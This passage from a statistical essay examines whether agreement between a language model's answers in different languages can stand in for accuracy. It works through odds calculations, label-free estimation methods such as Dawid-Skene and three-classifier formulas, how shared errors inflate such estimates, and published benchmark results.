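| 50% | 45% | 12.5% | 57.5% | 78% |
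| 20% | 18% | 20% | 38% | 47% |

The languages behave the same way in every row, but agreement is strong evidence that an answer is right in the first row, while in the last row an agreed answer is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. When the pivot is rarely right, most of the answers another language could match are wrong.

The calculation is easier in odds. A pivot accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 that the pivot is right. Agreement multiplies the odds by *r*/*w*, here 0.90/0.25 = 3.6, giving 14.4 to 1, or a probability of 94%. At a pivot accuracy of 20%, the odds start at 1 to 4 and rise to 3.6 to 4, or 47%.

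The ratio *r*/*w* measures how much an evaluator learns from a match. In World A, the languages agree on 65 of the 80 questions that the pivot gets right and 5 of the 20 that it gets wrong, so the ratio is 3.25. A match raises the probability that the pivot answer is right from 80% to 93%. In World B, the counts are 40 of 55 and 30 of 45, so the ratio is only 1.09. A match raises the probability from 55% to 57%, so the evaluator learns almost nothing by asking in a second language.

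A single precision for a whole test can also mislead. In this example, if pivot accuracy is 80% on the easy half of the questions and 20% on the hard half, the overall precision is 78%. But agreed answers are right 94% of the time on the easy half and 47% on the hard half. An evaluator who checks a few easy questions and applies the result to hard ones will overestimate how many agreed answers are correct.

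### Matches by chance

Even when a model's errors in two languages are independent, it can give the same wrong answer in both by chance. How often two wrong answers match depends on how many wrong answers are available and how evenly the model spreads its errors over them. If *q* is the probability of a particular wrong answer, given that the model is wrong, two independent wrong answers match with a probability equal to the sum of *q*² over all the wrong answers. With *k* options and every wrong one equally likely, this probability is 1/(*k* − 1).

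The next table is based on an assumed accuracy of 80% in the pivot language and 60% in the target language, with errors assumed to be independent. The model is then right in both languages on 48% of the questions and wrong in both on 8%.

| Kind of answer | Two wrong answers match | Shared errors | Agreement | Precision of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | always | 8.0% | 56.0% | 86% |
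| Four options, mistakes evenly spread | 33% | 2.7% | 50.7% | 95% |
| Four options, one attracting 70% of mistakes | 54% | 4.3% | 52.3% | 92% |
| Ten options, mistakes evenly spread | 11% | 0.9% | 48.9% | 98% |
| Free number, half of mistakes giving one value | 25% | 2.0% | 50.0% | 96% |
| Free number, every wrong value rare | almost never | near 0 | 48.0% | near 100% |

Wrong answers are less likely to match when the model must give a number than when it picks from a list, because a wrong calculation can produce almost any number. LLaMA 2's two wrong answers to the problem about Janet's ducks, 16 and 14, did not match. If the problem had been multiple choice, with 14, 16 and 26 as the only wrong options, unrelated errors would have been much more likely to lead to the same choice.

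However, if half of all wrong answers come from the same mistake, such as forgetting the muffins, two independent wrong answers will match at least a quarter of the time, which is not much better than with four options.

On a multiple-choice test, an agreement rate can match a model's accuracy without helping to identify the correct answers. A model that guesses at random among four options in each language has an accuracy of 25% and an agreement rate of 25%, because shared errors and rescues each make up 3/16 of the questions. But only a quarter of the agreed answers are right, the same proportion as among all its answers.

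If the model's guesses favour one letter, agreement rises without any gain in accuracy. An evaluator can prevent this by shuffling the options separately in each language and converting the letters back before comparing. A preference for the letter A then produces no more matches than random guessing would. Kappa also corrects for such a preference, because it estimates chance matches from how often the model uses each answer overall.

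Neither remedy removes shared errors that arise from the question itself. If the answers in World A and World B are numbers that seldom recur from one question to the next, the chance agreement that kappa subtracts is close to zero, and kappa is about 0.7 in both worlds. Chance also explains few of the shared mistakes in World B. With accuracies of 55% and 43% and independent errors, both answers would be wrong on about 26 questions in 100, and with four options the wrong answers would match on about 9. In World B, both are wrong on 42 and the wrong answers match on 30, so the two languages tend to produce errors on the same questions, and those errors tend to be the same wrong answer.

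### Estimating accuracy from three languages

With a third language, we can estimate accuracy without labels if we assume that errors in different languages are independent. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed the same problem for patient records, estimating how often individual observers made mistakes when the true answer was unavailable. Their method estimates each observer's error rates from a provisional set of answers, then uses those rates to revise the answers, giving more weight to reliable observers. It repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

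For yes/no questions there is a shorter calculation, which Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, applied to classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. Two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match, so group *D* is empty. If two languages have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ and are both wrong on a share *e*₁₂ of the questions, their agreement is

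*a*₁₂ = 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + 2*e*₁₂.

This holds for any two languages. The next step needs independence, which lets us replace *e*₁₂ with *e*₁ × *e*₂. It is safest to assume as well that each language is equally accurate on questions whose answer is yes and questions whose answer is no. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two accuracies, the equation becomes

2*a*₁₂ − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1).

Two languages are still not enough, because there is one equation and two unknowns. An agreement rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also 98% and 75%. Three languages have three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies, and the solution for the first language is

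(2*p*₁ − 1)² = (2*a*₁₂ − 1)(2*a*₁₃ − 1) / (2*a*₂₃ − 1).

If three languages have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% and their errors are independent, the first and second agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. An evaluator who knows only these agreement rates can double each one and subtract 1, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then (2*p*₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2*p*₁ − 1 is 0.8 and the first language's accuracy, *p*₁, is 90%. The same method gives 80% and 70% for the other two.

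The negative square root gives accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, which fit the same data. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data: A Probabilistic Logic Approach*, explain that no amount of data removes this ambiguity, because all the agreement rates would stay the same if every right answer became wrong and every wrong one right. They resolve it by assuming that most of the classifiers are better than chance. That is usually reasonable for a model's languages, but it is an assumption about accuracy, which is what the evaluator is trying to measure.

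The equation is simpler for free numerical answers. If independent wrong answers never coincide, two languages agree only when both are right, so *a*₁₂ = *p*₁*p*₂ and *p*₁² = *a*₁₂*a*₁₃ / *a*₂₃. Languages with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% would agree on 72%, 63% and 56% of questions, and the formula again gives the true accuracies.

### What shared errors do to the estimate

Now suppose the test has 1,000 yes/no questions. The three languages behave as before on 900 of them, but all three give the same wrong answer on the other 100. The agreement rates rise to 76.6%, 69.4% and 65.8%, and the true accuracies fall.

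| Language | True accuracy, first 900 questions | Estimate | True accuracy, all 1,000 questions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90.0% | 90.0% | 81.0% | 90.4% |
| Second | 80.0% | 80.0% | 72.0% | 82.9% |
| Third | 70.0% | 70.0% | 63.0% | 74.0% |

Each estimate is 9 to 11 points too high. The best language still appears to be 90% accurate, although it gets nearly one question in five wrong. The version for numerical answers has almost the same error, with estimates of 91%, 82% and 73%. A longer test would reduce the random variation in the estimates but would not correct this error.

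Treating the majority answer as the correct one does no better. On the full test, the three languages match the majority on 90%, 87% and 79% of the questions. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, objects that this method always returns plausible numbers, so its user never learns that the assumptions were wrong. The method is inaccurate even when errors are independent, because the majority is sometimes wrong and the weaker languages then get credit for agreeing with it. On the first 900 questions, it would give 89%, 85% and 77%.

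In this example, the estimates rank the languages correctly, but they can fail to do so when some languages share more mistakes than others. Kazakh and Russian may be such a pair, since Sapenov and Savelka observed that Claude worked through Kazakh questions partly in Russian. Suppose that on yes/no questions a model is right 80% of the time in English and 70% in both Kazakh and Russian. Its English errors are independent of the others, but its Kazakh and Russian answers are both wrong on 20% of the questions, rather than the 9% that independence would predict. English then agrees with each of the other two languages 62% of the time, and they agree with each other 80% of the time. The formula estimates accuracy at about 65% for English and 89% for the other two, so it ranks English last even though English is the most accurate.

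### Where the independence assumption is more plausible

These methods have produced good estimates when the answers came from separate sources. On two real data sets, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell's estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracies. One of their examples comes from NELL, a system that learns to sort noun phrases into categories such as cities and animals. One NELL classifier uses spelling, since a name ending in "burgh" may be a city, and another uses neighbouring words, such as "mayor of", so the two can be wrong for different reasons.

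Jung and Lease (2012), in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, compared several label-free methods on ten classifiers, each from a different team in a shared competition. They used 16,758 examples and tested the methods against 1,000 expert judgments. For three of the four performance measures, the estimated scores correlated strongly with the scores based on expert labels. The Dawid–Skene method was typically no better than a simple alternative, which drew each example's label from a randomly chosen classifier, scored every classifier against those labels, and averaged the scores over many draws. This was a favourable test, because ten teams' systems have more varied faults than one model answering in ten languages, and because a high correlation is possible even if every estimate is ten points too high.

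Errors are rarely fully independent, even when researchers try to make them so. Corrada-Emmanuel trained sets of three simple classifiers on separate data and gave each one different features of the items. Some of the resulting estimates were within about one percentage point of the truth. But the errors were not completely independent in any of the tests, and even small correlations remained difficult to handle.

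The languages of one model are far less separate than that. They share weights and much of their knowledge, and the model may reason in English whatever the language of the question. The questions are translations of one another, so an ambiguity in the original can affect all of them. These causes, which a later section examines, all make *e*₁₂ larger than *e*₁ × *e*₂.

### Attempts to relax or test the assumption

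Platanios, Blum and Mitchell say that competing classifiers do not make independent errors in most practical applications. For such cases, they treat the error rate of every group of classifiers as a separate unknown. With *N* classifiers, there are 2^*N* − 1 unknowns and 2^*N* − *N* − 1 agreement rates, so there are always *N* too few agreement rates to determine the unknowns. MGSM's ten languages plus English would give 2,036 agreement rates for 2,047 unknowns. Many solutions fit the agreement rates, and they choose the one in which the errors are as close to independent as possible.

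The relaxed method works when the true errors are nearly independent, but it fails on the example with 100 shared errors. Three yes/no answerers with fully independent errors and accuracies of 90.4%, 82.9% and 74.0% would produce exactly the agreement rates observed in that example. The method selects this solution because it has no dependence between errors, and so returns the same inflated accuracies.

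Another approach is to look for signs that the assumption has failed, such as an impossible accuracy estimate. If one language agrees with each of two others on 90% of yes/no questions, and those two agree with each other on 80%, the formula puts the first language's accuracy at about 102%. Corrada-Emmanuel uses impossible results of this kind to reject groups of classifiers whose errors are too strongly correlated. This check would not catch the inflated estimates in the table above, because they all fall between 0% and 100%.

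A fourth language allows a further check, because each language then belongs to three different trios, and each trio gives an estimate of that language's accuracy. If those estimates differ by more than sampling error would explain, the errors are not independent. Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020), in *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners*, conjecture that, conversely, matching estimates would prove independence. They support this with experiments on three data sets.

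Languages of similar quality could pass such a check while sharing many errors. Suppose four languages are each right on 80% of 900 questions, with independent errors, and all give the same wrong answer on another 100. Every pair then agrees on 71.2% of the questions, and the estimated accuracy from every trio is 82.6%, although the true figure is 72%. The fuller calculation of Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues, which uses the counts of all eight ways three classifiers can vote, would also give the same result for every trio, because the counts would be the same. Consistent estimates are therefore only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, although inconsistent ones are a useful warning.

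### Bias towards one answer, and difficult questions

Corrada-Emmanuel identifies another weakness of the short formula in the work of Platanios, Blum and Mitchell. He accepts their general agreement equations but rejects replacing *e*₁₂ with *e*₁ × *e*₂. Two classifiers' errors can be independent on the questions whose answer is yes, and independent on those whose answer is no, yet the classifiers can still be wrong together more often than *e*₁ × *e*₂ over the whole test.

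For example, suppose half the questions have the answer yes, and a model tends to say yes in all three languages. In each language it is right on 95% of the yes questions and 65% of the no questions, or 80% overall. Within each half, its errors are independent across languages. Any two languages then agree on 90.5% of the yes questions and 54.5% of the no questions, or 72.5% overall. The formula converts this into an accuracy of 83.5%, which is 3.5 points too high. The step is valid if at least one language in each pair is equally accurate on yes and no questions, which is why the derivation above assumed equal accuracy.

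*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) avoids this problem by estimating accuracy on each class separately. The method scores yes as 1 and no as −1, then calculates the covariances between classifiers, which measure how much their answers vary together. It uses the covariances between pairs to identify the better classifiers and those among groups of three to estimate how common each class is. In the example, the formulas give the correct 95% and 65%. The method assumes that the questions are independent draws from one population, that the classifiers' errors are independent within each class, and that more than half of the classifiers are better than random. When these assumptions hold, the error of the estimates shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions, so using four times as many questions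 halves the error.

Separating the classes doesn't help when the relevant difference between questions is difficulty. Suppose the numbers are the same, but the first half of the test is easy questions and the second half is hard ones, with yes and no equally common in both. The agreement rate is again 72.5% and the formula again returns 83.5%. Jaffe and colleagues' method makes the same mistake, because within the yes questions, answers in different languages still tend to be wrong on the same hard items. This can happen without any copying between languages, since many of the same questions would be hard even for unrelated models.

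*Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009) presents a model of image labelling that estimates the difficulty of each image together with the skill of each labeller and the true label. This model outperformed majority voting on simulated and real data. Estimating the difficulty of each question would help when a language model gives different wrong answers in different languages, but not when it gives the same wrong answer in all of them, because the same agreement would appear on an easy question that it answered correctly in every language.

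Arithmetic problems also fit the Dawid–Skene method poorly because their answers don't form a fixed set of categories. The method estimates how often an observer mistakes one category for another, which works for diagnoses because they recur from patient to patient. But the right answer to an MGSM problem may be a number that never appears again, and in multiple-choice tests, option C has no fixed meaning from one question to the next. An evaluator can simplify the model to a single accuracy per language, but then can't distinguish one kind of mistake from another. Even with fixed categories, estimation is harder when there are more than two. Jaffe and colleagues prove that with three or more, the averages and pairwise covariances they use are in general not enough to recover every kind of confusion.

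### Making mistakes differ, and catching them by logic

In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe the problem in terms that fit a pivot language well. They compare a model with a second "check" model and count every disagreement as an error. The estimate is exact if the check model agrees wherever the first model is right (no rescues) and disagrees wherever it is wrong (no shared errors). They find that the first condition usually holds approximately, because both models learn from the same training data. The second may fail because the check model makes similar mistakes, which makes the accuracy estimate too high.

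Their remedy is to train a group of check models that disagree more on the items the first model gets wrong. The method flags items where the group disagrees with the first model, gives them a different label, trains a new group with the help of these labels, and repeats. The group catches a wrong answer if most of its members are right, or if they are wrong in different ways. Across 59 tasks the method achieved the best results to that date, and on iWildCam, a test of wildlife photographs, it cut the estimation error by at least 70%. The guarantee depends on the check models being either right or varied on the remaining errors.

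Asking the same model in more languages adds check models, but nobody has trained them to differ. If they share the first model's mistake, the evaluator gets several matching wrong answers instead of two. This is another reason to choose an additional pivot for its independence as well as its accuracy.

Logical constraints can expose some shared errors without labels. Platanios, Poon and colleagues use rules about which categories exclude each other. For example, nothing is both a city and an animal, so if one classifier accepts a phrase as a city and another accepts it as an animal, at least one of them is wrong. With such rules, they estimated accuracy to within a few percent of the true value on four data sets.

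The same idea could be applied to questions in several languages. If a model's English and Swahili answers both give a person's birth year as 1950 and death year as 1940, at least one of those years is wrong in both languages. A negative number of eggs is also wrong in any language. These checks find only errors that break a rule, so the true number of errors may be higher. If an evaluator finds 30 wrong answers this way among 1,000 questions on which the languages agree, they can conclude without gold labels that the precision of agreement is at most 97%.

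## How often models agree when the pivot answer is right and when it is wrong

Evaluators need gold labels to measure how often the target-language answer matches the pivot answer when the pivot is right and when it is wrong. The examples above used rates of 90% and 25%. In most published results, the match rate when the pivot is right is between 82% and 98%. The rate when the pivot is wrong varies far more, from 12% for small models on arithmetic to 55% for GPT-5 on multiple-choice exam questions.

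### Small models on arithmetic

Zhao and colleagues, whose training method rewards agreement with the pivot, report that target answers matched the pivot in 82% to 98% of cases when the pivot was right and in 12% to 35% when it was wrong. They tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters: Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct. The test sets were MGSM and MSVAMP, another collection of translated arithmetic problems, in English and nine other languages, including German, French, Swahili and Bengali.

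At these rates, a match multiplies the odds that the pivot answer is right by between 2.3 (82/35) and 8.2 (98/12). The table converts these two limits into precision, the share of matching pivot answers that are right. Most cases should fall between the two columns, because the ends of the ranges may come from different languages or test sets.

| Pivot accuracy | Precision at 82% and 35% | Precision at 98% and 12% |
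|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 80% | 90% | 97% |
| 50% | 70% | 89% |
| 20% | 37% | 67% |

Agreement is therefore useful evidence, since even in the worst case a match makes the pivot answer noticeably more likely to be right. But when the questions are hard, wrong pivot answers are also matched often enough to matter. In the last row, between a third and almost two-thirds of the agreed answers are wrong. Because the answers are numbers, unrelated mistakes would seldom match, so a match rate of 12% to 35% for wrong answers suggests mistakes with a common cause.

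The experiment may have raised that rate by having the model write the pivot question, its own English translation, before answering in the target language. A mistranslation could then affect both answers. Translation errors were common enough to affect the scores. When Zhao and colleagues supplied the original English question instead, DeepSeekMath's average on MGSM rose from 72.4% to 81.4%, and its Swahili score rose from 49.2% to 73.2%.

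The paper does not state clearly whether the match rates were measured before or after the training stage that rewards agreement. That stage rewards agreement with right and wrong pivot answers alike, so a model without it might match less often in both cases.

### Larger models on exam questions

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad, 2026) provides a more recent comparison. It tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in October 2025, all with reasoning switched on, using 433 four-option questions in electrical and computer engineering. Each model answered the questions in the original Persian and in an English translation that one author made and the other checked. The paper reports how many questions each model got right in only one language and how often it chose the same option in both. Those figures determine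 how often the two answers agree when the pivot answer is right and when it is wrong.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 315 | 310 | 268 | 271 |
| Only English right | 34 | 30 | 48 | 37 |
| Only Persian right (rescues) | 28 | 29 | 37 | 38 |
| Same wrong option (shared errors) | 46 | 48 | 56 | 53 |
| Both wrong, different options | 10 | 16 | 24 | 34 |
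| **Persian matches a right English answer** | 90% | 91% | 85% | 88% |
| **Persian matches a wrong English answer** | 55% | 52% | 48% | 42% |
| **Precision of agreement** | 87% | 87% | 83% | 84% |

These models match right answers about as often as the small models do, but they match wrong ones much more often, so a match multiplies the odds that the English answer is right by only 1.6 to 2.1. For GPT-5, a match raises the probability from 81% to 87%.

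The multiple-choice format explains only part of the difference from arithmetic. Random choices among three wrong options would match a third of the time, but when GPT-5 was wrong in both languages, it chose the same wrong option on 46 of 56 questions (82%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the share was 61%. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the four models, but its errors were also the most alike across languages.

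The test setup may explain some of these matches. Two-fifths of the questions depend on a figure, and each model saw the same image in both languages, so it could misread a circuit diagram the same way twice. The formulas were also identical. The models ran in Perplexity, a commercial search service, with web retrieval on, so they could have found the same misleading page both times. If the official answer key was wrong, a model that answered correctly in both languages would be counted as making the same error twice. Models might match a wrong pivot answer less often on text-only questions without web access.

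A mismatch was also poor evidence against the Persian answer. GPT-5's English and Persian answers differed on 72 questions, and the Persian answer was right on 28 of them. Claude's answers differed on 109 questions, with the English answer right on 37 and the Persian answer right on 38. Using Claude's English answer whenever the two differed would have resulted in one fewer correct answer than keeping the Persian one.

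### What is known about 2026 models

No published study appears to report how often the answers of a frontier model released in 2026 agree across languages when the pivot answer is right and when it is wrong. The closest evidence is from *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026), which compared the written reasoning of six models across seven languages. The six include Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. The models answered academic multiple-choice questions, yes/no commonsense questions and university science problems.

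Across all six models, 11,401 English–Chinese and English–Spanish pairs had matching answers. The shared answer was right in 11,176 of these and wrong in 225. The precision of agreement was therefore 98%, much higher than on the Iranian exams.

The choice of questions makes this figure too favourable. All 225 shared errors come from questions that the model answered correctly in two to five of the seven languages. This excludes questions it got wrong in every language, where shared errors should be most common. Even within this easier selection, the shared errors were mainly on the harder questions.

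The published counts pool the six models and leave out the pairs in which only one language was right, so they cannot show how often Claude Opus 4.6's answers in other languages match its English answer when the English answer is wrong. Someone checking a current model will have to measure this on their own questions. The Iranian results are a reason not to assume the rate falls as models improve.

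### When agreement rises by more than accuracy explains

Agreement can also change over time for one model, for instance after a new prompt or another round of training. If it rises, the evaluator will want to know whether the answers have improved. A model that becomes more accurate will usually agree with itself more, because two right answers match. Diskind and colleagues devised a test that separates this effect from any other increase in agreement. It needs gold labels and has four steps:

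1. Sort each pair of answers to the same question into one of three groups: both correct, one correct, or both incorrect.
2. For the old method, calculate the share of pairs that match within each group.
3. Apply those shares to the group sizes under the new method. The total is the agreement to expect if only accuracy had changed.
4. Compare this expected figure with the agreement actually observed.

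The test was applied to factual questions. The old method had the model answer directly in the language of the question. The new one had it work through each question in several languages, and a vote decided the answer. Agreement rose from 49.8% to 74.1%. The improvement in accuracy alone would be expected to raise it to 68.1%, which leaves 6.0 points unexplained. Letting the model choose one language to reason in raised agreement to 70.8%, 4.3 points more than expected. Reasoning in the question's own language raised it to 58.5%, only 1.7 points more than expected.

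Looking at the three groups separately shows what the extra 6 points could consist of. Two correct answers should almost always match, and a correct answer should almost never match an incorrect one, so agreement rates have little room to change except among pairs in which both answers are incorrect. The table shows an invented split that fits the published agreement figures to within a point. It also fits the method's accuracies on a broad set of Wikidata facts, 54.6% before and 72.3% after.

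| Group | Share of pairs, before | Matching, before | Share of pairs, after | Matching, expected | Matching, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 40% | 40% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| One correct | 30% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Both incorrect | 30% | 10% | 18% | 6% | 12% |
| **Total** | 100% | 50% | 100% | 68% | 74% |

In this example, the share of incorrect pairs that match rises from a third to two-thirds with the new method. The precision of agreement rises from 80% to 84%, but it would have reached 91% without the additional shared errors. The new method gives better answers, but a match is weaker evidence of correctness than the gain in accuracy would suggest.

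With the new method, the model works through a question in much the same set of languages before the vote, whether the question is asked in Hebrew or French. The two final answers are therefore based on similar material and should tend to agree, whether they are right or wrong.

The true split may be less stark. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether answers were correct, and a language model also judged whether they were consistent. Such a judge can miss that two correct answers name the same person in different ways, so some of the 6 points could come from correct answers whose wording became more uniform. Match rates for the separate groups would settle the question, but the paper doesn't give them. Its table of results also doesn't name the model.

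Diskind and colleagues count the extra consistency as a benefit because it makes a system more predictable, which is reasonable for someone building a product. But agreement rose by 24 points and accuracy by about 18, so someone using agreement in place of an answer key could overestimate the gain in accuracy by about 6 points.

### Whether agreement ranks models as accuracy does

Agreement may be enough for an evaluator who only needs to rank models, and on the Iranian exams it ranked them roughly correctly. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave the same answer across languages on 83% of questions, compared with 75% for each of the other two models, and they were also more accurate. For all four models, agreement was about four points higher than accuracy in Persian.

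*MUBENCH* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows a much broader comparison. The MuBench benchmark contains the same questions in 61 languages, taken from well-known English tests that GPT-4o translated. The paper reports accuracy and agreement for GPT-4o and 23 open models.

On BMLAMA, a test of factual knowledge, ranking the 24 models by agreement with English gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Only two pairs of neighbouring models swap places, and the accuracies within each pair differ by less than half a point. This is the best published evidence for using agreement to rank models.

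The result is very different on MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Gemma-3-1B has the highest agreement of the 24 models, at 92.6%, but the lowest accuracy, at 32.7%, which is about what guessing among three options would give. Babel-83B, the most accurate at 85.3%, agrees with its English answers 88.3% of the time. Gemma-3-1B most likely chooses the same option for nearly every question. Agreement minus accuracy equals shared errors minus rescues, so Gemma-3-1B must have given the same wrong answer in both languages on at least about 60% of the questions.

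The next table compares GPT-4o with Gemma-2-27B. Accuracy is the average over MuBench's languages, and agreement is the average match with English.

| Test | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o agreement | Gemma-2-27B accuracy | Gemma-2-27B agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 70.0% | 69.7% | 34.1% | 58.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 87.3% | 89.2% | 35.7% | 51.8% |
| BMLAMA (facts) | 66.9% | 74.7% | 56.1% | 62.8% |
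| MultiNLI (inference) | 69.8% | 79.3% | 75.4% | 77.8% |

For GPT-4o, agreement is within two points of accuracy on MMLU and ARC-Challenge but 8 to 10 points too high on the other two tests. Gemma shows nearly the reverse pattern, with an error of 24 points on MMLU and only 2 on MultiNLI. On MultiNLI, agreement also ranks the two models in the wrong order. An evaluator could not measure how far agreement overestimates accuracy on one test and use that to correct the estimate on another.

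On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o is considerably more accurate than Gemma-3-27B, but its answers in other languages match its English answers only 43.9% of the time, against 74.5% for Gemma. Even the tiny Qwen3-0.6B reaches 63.5%. Han and colleagues take GPT-4o's low figure to mean that its correct answers overlap less between languages. Another possible cause is the scoring, since GPT-4o had to write out its answer, while for the open models the researchers took the option the model gave the highest probability. Many science options contain formulas or numbers that look the same in every language, so a model that is biased toward a certain kind of option, whatever the question, will make the same choice across languages.

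Agreement is easiest to confuse with accuracy when a model favours one answer. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares models' answers to yes/no political votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Grok and Qwen each gave the same answer in all four languages on 83.3% of the votes. But Grok voted yes only 6% to 17% of the time, depending on the language. At those rates, it would have been unanimous on about 61% of the votes even if its answers in each language were independent. Qwen voted yes and no about equally often, and the same calculation gives about 12%. The same score therefore reflects much more real consistency in Qwen than in Grok. GPT-5.4 was unanimous on 97.9% of the votes, one of the few agreement rates available for a 2026 model. None of these rates can be compared with accuracy, because a political vote has no correct answer.

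Gold labels do not fully protect against this problem. *SWORD* (2026) tests whether models reject false versions of facts taken from Wikidata, and compares which statements they judge correctly in each language. Qwen3 looked stable across languages on the false statements because it tended to answer "False" to everything, so it also rejected many true statements in Asian languages. A test needs a balance of true and false statements to reveal this bias.

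Before ranking models by agreement, an evaluator should check how often each model gives each answer and set aside any model that picks the same option most of the time. The ranking is most believable when the models vary their answers, score well above chance, and all use the same answer format.

### Comparing long answers

A long answer, such as a paragraph about genetics, can be partly right, or right but incomplete. *Found in Translation* (Gupta, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for evaluating such answers called Translate then Evaluate. A separate system translates the model's answer from another language, such as Hindi, into English. An evaluator then compares the translation with the model's English answer to the same question, without using an answer key.

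To compare the information in a Hindi answer and an English one, a language model breaks one answer into claims and checks how many the other supports. It first measures the share of the Hindi claims that appear in the English answer. It then does the reverse, so that a short, vague Hindi answer cannot score well just because nothing in it conflicts with the English. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two shares. If the English answer supports 80% of the Hindi claims but the Hindi answer supports only 40% of the English ones, the score is 0.53.

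Gupta and colleagues tested 12 models on 150 questions in 30 languages. GPT-4o had the highest average score, 0.68, and Llama-3.1-8B the lowest, 0.32. Aya-Expanse-8B averaged 0.59 in languages written in the Latin script and 0.11 in those written in Indic scripts. Loss in translation can't explain the 0.11, because English answers that the researchers translated into Hindi, Malayalam or Tamil and back still scored between 0.86 and 0.91 against the originals.

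Large gaps of this kind show where a model's answers change drastically with the language. For example, Llama-3 8B explained Mendel's laws of inheritance in 365 words in English but only 85 in Hindi, and the Hindi version was incomplete and wrong. A developer could find such failures in dozens of languages without hiring a biologist who speaks each one.

Smaller differences are harder to interpret. The back-translation check compares an English answer with a translated copy of itself, but two English answers that a model writes separately may also select different facts, and the paper does not measure how much they overlap. A score of 0.68 in another language is a minor loss if separate English answers typically score 0.75 against each other, but a serious one if they score 0.95. Sampling a second English answer to every question would make this comparison possible.

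The score also does not measure whether either answer is true, because the method uses the English answer as the reference without checking it. If a model names the wrong discoverer in both languages, its score goes up, while a true fact that appears only in the Hindi answer lowers the score. Gupta and colleagues suppose that consistency rises with performance, but they do not test this against labelled answers. They cite GPT-4o's lead over its smaller version, though Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly below its own smaller version, Flash-Lite.

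Answers can differ between languages without being wrong. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) criticizes studies of medical answers for assuming, without evidence, that the right answer is the same in every language. Some of these studies used answers written by Spanish physicians as the key for all languages without consulting physicians elsewhere. If medical practice differs between two countries, a model that gives both groups of patients the same advice could score perfectly and still mislead one group.

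Gupta and colleagues also used the same framework to compare tone instead of facts. For 100 messages from people seeking emotional support, they checked whether each pair of replies showed the same three forms of empathy. Aya-Expanse-8B scored 0.65 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.60, although Aya was far behind on consistency of information, so a high score on one kind of consistency doesn't imply a high score on another.

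### Counting only what the other language loses

Ordinary agreement scores rise when a model makes the same mistake in both languages. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by taking only the claims that a model judges correctly in English and counting how many it gets wrong in another language.

One study tested eight open models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, on statements such as "Colorado shares border with Wyoming" in English and seven other languages. Of the claims they judged correctly in English, the models misjudged an average of 15.7% in the other languages. The figure was 28.5% for Mistral-7B and 9.7% for Qwen-32B. A correction to the models' internal activations reduced the average to 12.3%. These error rates are worse than they may seem, because a model that guessed between true and false in the second language would misjudge only about half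 of those claims.

In the notation used earlier, the measure is *P* / (*B* + *P*), the share of right pivot answers that the target language gets wrong. Although the two imaginary tests have the same agreement rate of 70%, this share is 19% (15 out of 80) in World A and 27% (15 out of 55) in World B. But the measure leaves out shared errors, which are the main difference between the tests. World A has 5 and World B has 30. An evaluator who wants to know how often matching answers are right still has to count these errors separately.

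The measure needs gold labels, but fewer than a full evaluation does. If each question has only one right answer, any target-language answer that differs from a right English answer must be wrong. An evaluator who reads only English can therefore measure the loss in dozens of languages by marking the English answers and having a program compare the other answers with those that are right. This does not give the accuracy in those languages, because it misses rescues, which occur on questions the model got wrong in English.

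A bias toward one answer can also distort this measure. A model that answered "true" to everything would be right about every true claim in both English and Arabic, so the measure would show no loss between the two. Ahmad and colleagues guard against this by using equal numbers of true and false claims and setting the threshold separately for each language, so that the model accepts about half the claims in each.

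Measuring only how many right English answers become wrong in another language can also make ordinary variation look like a weakness in that language. On the Iranian exams, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 12.0% of the questions it had answered correctly in English wrong in Persian, and 12.3% of those it had answered correctly in Persian wrong in English. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad ran each question once per language, so they cannot tell how many of these answers would have changed on a second attempt in the same language. An evaluator who reports the first figure should also report the second, and the share of right answers that become wrong between two runs in English.

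## Why a model gives the same wrong answer in two languages

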